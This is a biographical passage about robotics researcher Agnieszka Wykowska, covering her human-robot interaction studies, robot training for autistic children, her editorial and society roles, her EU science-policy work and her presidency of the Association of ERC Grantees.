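Since InStance ended, the unit has studied joint agency, the feeling that "we" did something together. Navare, Ciardo and colleagues (2024) found in *Science Robotics* that this feeling depends on whether people attribute intentions to the robot they are acting with. A 2026 conference poster by Gao, Woźniak and colleagues, listed on Wykowska's Italian Institute of Technology profile, complicates this finding. They also examined sensory attenuation, the brain's weaker response to events that a person has caused. When the robot expressed intentionality, sensory attenuation increased but people reported less joint agency. InStance was meant to provide objective measures in place of subjective reports, but here the two gave opposite results. Researchers still have to decide which, if either, captures joint agency.

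Another line of work concerns robots that make decisions involving human values. In *Evaluating human perception of value-laden decisions made by a humanoid robot* (2025), Ciupińska, Wiedemann and colleagues had iCub describe 30 scenarios in which its actions violated privacy, freedom or social norms to varying degrees. Participants were most tolerant of violations of freedom and least tolerant of violations of norms, with privacy in between. This ranking is hard to generalise because it depends on the scenarios; a mild restriction of someone's freedom will seem more acceptable than a gross breach of manners. The researchers mainly wanted to develop an indirect measure of how much people care about each value. *From labs to living rooms*, a 2024 preprint of the study, reported that response times rose with the severity of the violation.

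In 2026 Marchesi, Ciupińska and colleagues published *Stability of value perception* in *Scientific Reports*, which issued a correction the same year. They found that how they described iCub had little influence on the moral qualities people attributed to it. *Value Projection*, apparently an earlier version, compared three descriptions of how the robot makes moral decisions, and people tended to treat it as a moral agent whichever one they received. In the gaze experiments of 2012, by contrast, instructions about who controlled the robot's eyes made a large difference. Telling people that a human is in control may affect them more than telling them how a robot makes decisions.

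The unit has also returned to the question of culture. The original InStance Test baseline came entirely from Italian speakers. At a 2026 artificial intelligence conference, Wiedemann, Marchesi and colleagues presented a study of how people in Spain attribute intentions to humanoid robots.

### From autism training to RONIN

Wykowska has worked on robot-assisted training for autistic children since at least 2015, when she co-authored a paper on using a robot to teach them joint attention. The Genoa unit developed this into training protocols during InStance, and her final report describes their effect on children's social cognition as "excellent". Ghiglino, Floris and colleagues (2025) then reported a randomised controlled trial in which they used a humanoid robot to train theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people think and feel. Random assignment is important because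 children's social skills also develop without training.

In 2024 the ERC gave Wykowska a €150,000 Proof of Concept grant for RONIN, short for "Robot Training Independence", which runs until 2026. It is for adolescents with developmental disabilities, who practise everyday situations in role-plays with a robot. They cover self-care, dealing with other people and coping with stressful situations such as an exam or a job interview. The plan is to give therapists a complete kit with scripts, props, robot behaviours and a control interface, and to test it with clinical groups.

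Wykowska expects the adolescents in RONIN to benefit from a robot because it is simpler and more predictable than a person and puts them under less social pressure. This is almost the opposite of the case for human-like timing in the Turing test. The robot can also take over long, repetitive role-plays, leaving the therapist free to monitor the adolescents' progress.

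## Journal, society and science-policy roles

Wykowska now edits the *International Journal of Social Robotics*, which published her 2011 paper with Maldonado and Beetz, the 2014 study of robot hands and the 2015 Turing test. She has also been president of a European neuroscience society and represented individual researchers in talks with the European Commission, and she now leads an association of scientists who have held ERC grants.

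### Editorial work

The journal covers robots that interact with people and publishes work by both engineers and social scientists. In the January 2020 issue, one paper gave a method for working out how a robot should turn an object before handing it over. Another reported that people may feel guilty when a robot acting as their avatar behaves badly, even if they never meant it to. Readers downloaded the journal's articles about 750,000 times in 2023.

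Wykowska joined the editorial board of the *International Journal of Social Robotics* in late 2013 as one of ten new members. Chellali, her co-author on the robot-hand study, joined at the same time. By January 2020 she was one of three editors-in-chief, with the journal's founder, Shuzhi Sam Ge, and Oussama Khatib. She probably already had the title in 2019, but the exact date of her appointment is unclear. By mid-2024 she shared the title with Serena Ivaldi, while Ge had become founding editor-in-chief and Khatib co-editor-in-chief. According to the journal, Ivaldi leads research on humanoid robots at the French institute Inria and works on combining machine learning with robot control.

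Wykowska was already on the journal's board when the 2014 and 2015 papers came out. This is common in a small field, and board members do not normally have a say over their own submissions. Still, the review of those two papers was less independent than it would have been at a journal she had no connection with.

Around 2019 Wykowska was also an associate editor in the Cognition section of *Frontiers in Psychology*, a large open-access journal whose associate editors find reviewers for papers and oversee the review. Her current IIT profile does not list this post, so she may have given it up. In 2018 and 2019 she was a guest editor of an issue of *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B* on applying neuroscience to human-robot interaction, and of a collection in *Frontiers in Robotics and AI* on computational approaches to social interaction. She and Lola Cañamero chaired the awards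 at the 2019 International Conference on Social Robotics in Madrid.

### A neuroscience society, IIT and a return to Munich

Wykowska was president of the European Society for Cognitive and Affective Neuroscience (ESCAN) from 2022 to 2024. Affective neuroscience is the study of emotion in the brain. ESCAN (2025) says it aims to promote research on human cognitive, affective and social neuroscience, particularly by helping researchers collaborate and exchange information.

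The society held a conference in Ghent in 2024, the year her term ended. University of Vienna researchers spoke there about how opioids and dopamine affect people's responses to social rewards and why exposure to nature relieves pain, according to the university's *ESCAN 2024* (2024). Research on robots is a small part of the society's broad field. Her IIT profile gives the dates of her presidency but does not describe what she did as president.

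Wykowska coordinates the Center for Human Technologies, a research centre at the Italian Institute of Technology (IIT), and sits on the Board of the Scientific Director, who heads the institute's research. The IIT profile lists both roles as current but gives no start dates.

She has also renewed her connection with TU Munich as a Hans Fischer Senior Fellow of its Institute for Advanced Study. These fellowships bring established researchers from elsewhere to work with a group at the university. The university's *Enriching Our Team* announced that she would join Gordon Cheng's Institute for Cognitive Systems in 2023. She had been a senior researcher there until 2016.

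She and Cheng still publish together. Her Italian Institute of Technology profile lists a 2026 paper by Martin Munoz, Berberich, Cheng and Wykowska on the sense of agency, the feeling of having caused something oneself. They reported that artificial vibrations on the skin can produce the brain activity that accompanies this feeling. The paper appeared in a journal of rehabilitation engineering, and the finding could matter for people who need a device to replace lost touch.

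### From the European Parliament to the ERA Forum

Wykowska's policy work started with two invitations. In May 2018 she presented her research at a European Parliament meeting called "Investing in young researchers, shaping Europe's future". The meeting was about what society gains from fundamental science, which aims to understand something rather than solve a particular practical problem. InStance is a reasonable example here because it took a question from the philosophy of mind and also led to training for autistic children, though one project can't show how often fundamental research turns out to be useful.

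The second invitation came from the European Commission, which held a debate on women in science on 11 February 2019, the International Day of Women and Girls in Science. Wykowska spoke alongside Carlos Moedas, then the EU's research commissioner, and two other women scientists.

In an interview from about the same time, Wykowska said that women face much more pressure than men to stay at home, look after children or work part-time. She called the pressure subtle and often implicit. A woman who works long hours and can't always give her child a warm lunch may hear "oh, poor child", she said, but people say this much less often to fathers. She thought such remarks make women feel guilty about the time they spend working, and so more likely to slow down or give up their careers. She suggested changing attitudes early, perhaps from elementary school. She also wanted advertisers to stop showing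 women at home or in traditionally female jobs while showing men as professionals and academics.

The interviewer had asked her for one change that would help, so her answer does not mean that she thinks attitudes matter more than childcare or secure contracts. She also said that the frequent moves of an academic career are perhaps harder for women. She still advised following one's passion, because with passion "everything is solvable". This advice fits awkwardly with her other remarks, because if guilt and other people's expectations drive women out of science, some of the women who leave presumably had plenty of passion.

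From 2022 to 2025 Wykowska was a delegate to the ERA Forum, where the European Commission discusses policy on the European Research Area (ERA) with national governments and interested groups such as universities and research funders. The ERA is the EU's long-running attempt to let researchers and knowledge move between its countries as easily as within one. Wykowska represented "individual researchers and innovators". Researchers have good reason to have their own delegates, because they do not always want the same things as the institutions that employ them, for example over short contracts.

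She shared the task with Renaud Jolivet, a professor of neural engineering at Maastricht University. According to the Young Academy of Europe's *About the YAE Prize*, five organisations nominated Jolivet, including the Association of ERC Grantees, which Wykowska now leads. The academy credits Wykowska with using the position to press for more support for fundamental science and early-career scientists.

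### The Association of ERC Grantees

The Association of ERC Grantees (AERG) is a Brussels-based non-profit whose members are scientists who hold or have held an ERC grant. They govern it through a General Assembly and an elected board of 12 to 18 people. The European University Association's *Launch of AERG, the new Association of ERC Grantees* put the number of grantees at about 10,000 when the association began. By 2025 there were more than 14,000.

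After a General Assembly, AERG announced Wykowska's election as president in an undated notice. AERG (2025) still called her "our Board Member" on 17 October, and she appears as president on the association's board list for December 2025, so she must have taken over between mid-October and the end of that year.

The association campaigns for more money for fundamental research and more independence for the ERC. In an early appeal, *Association of ERC Grantees calls on European leaders to protect Horizon Europe's budget*, AERG objected to plans for Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, that would give the ERC at least 16.6% less than its Scientific Council had requested. That figure is relative to the request, so it doesn't show whether the ERC would have received less than before. In early 2024, after the EU had cut Horizon Europe by €2.1 billion, AERG backed the Scientific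 Council's call to double spending on research and innovation.

The argument about independence became urgent in 2025, when the EU was discussing what should follow Horizon Europe. AERG's *The "immune system" of a safe and equal Europe is in danger* warned that tying the next programme closely to a planned European Competitiveness Fund would endanger the ERC's autonomy and so its mission. The ERC lets researchers choose their own topics and funds the proposals that expert panels rate most highly. Presumably the worry is that a competitiveness fund would favour research with a foreseeable economic use. That May, AERG asked for both more autonomy and more funding for the ERC in a statement approved by its board.

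All the association's members have received ERC money, so it has an obvious interest in the outcome. A supporter of the Competitiveness Fund could reply that taxpayers are entitled to expect an economic return. AERG answers that ERC projects have produced innovation as well as knowledge. That may well be true, but it is hard to know what the same money would have achieved if the EU had spent it differently.

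The association took all these positions before Wykowska became president, and they are not her own statements. On the Competitiveness Fund, it quoted its then vice president, the behavioural scientist Karin Roelofs, who compared fundamental research to an immune system.

Another statement, which AERG had published by May 2026, probably does date from Wykowska's presidency. The ERC had announced restrictions on resubmitting grant proposals, and its Scientific Council decided to adjust them after researchers raised concerns. In the *Joint statement ERC proposal evaluation*, AERG and a network called Ambassadors for the ERC welcomed the Council's willingness to reconsider and attributed the dispute to wider structural pressures on the ERC. Such restrictions save reviewers' time, but they also exclude applicants who could have improved a rejected proposal. Because the statement is a joint position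 of two organisations, it is again not evidence of Wykowska's own view of the rules.

### The André Mischke prize

On 17 October 2025, shortly before she became president of AERG, Wykowska received the André Mischke prize at a conference in Barcelona. The Young Academy of Europe, an organisation of early- and mid-career researchers, has awarded the prize every year since 2017 and renamed it in 2019 after Mischke, the academy's founding chair. It rewards work in science, science communication and evidence-informed policymaking, and support for younger scholars. It includes €1,000 if the academy has the funds. Jolivet, her fellow delegate to the ERA Forum, won it in 2023.

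The Young Academy of Europe said Wykowska's commitment to science communication and policy set her apart. It cited her work at the ERA Forum, her involvement with the Robert Bosch Foundation and the European Conclave, and her promotion of equity in science. It also praised her research, including more than 90 publications and the robot training for autistic children. Local rehabilitation centres had adopted the training, which the academy said had brought "tangible improvements in social skills".

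The prize citation lists positions, events and causes, but no policy that changed because of her. This is only a minor criticism, since one delegate's influence on a large committee is hard to trace. Still, the prize is better evidence of how active and well regarded she is in science policy than of what she has achieved there.

### What she tells the public about robots

The Genoa unit's experiments have brought Wykowska much press coverage, some of which overstates the research. When the study of eye contact with a robot came out, Euronews' *Robots can trick us into thinking we are socially interacting* (2021) quoted "one of the researchers" as saying that the brain "processes the robot gaze as a social signal", which then affects people's decisions. The headline is a stronger claim, because being tricked means believing something false. A person's brain can react to a robot's gaze, and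 the person can take longer to decide, even when they know that nobody is looking.

Wykowska's own comments, such as those on robots in operating rooms and on medication reminders, tend to be more practical. In them she discusses how people react to robots and says little about AI risk or governance.

Her unit has continued to study robots' social signals. In a 2026 paper listed on her Italian Institute of Technology profile, Ari, Woźniak, De Tommaso and Wykowska studied how people respond when their own actions change a robot's expression. Sensory attenuation occurred when participants made the robot look happy but not when they made it look sad. People's brains therefore seem to respond to what a robot's face expresses, and not only to having made it move.
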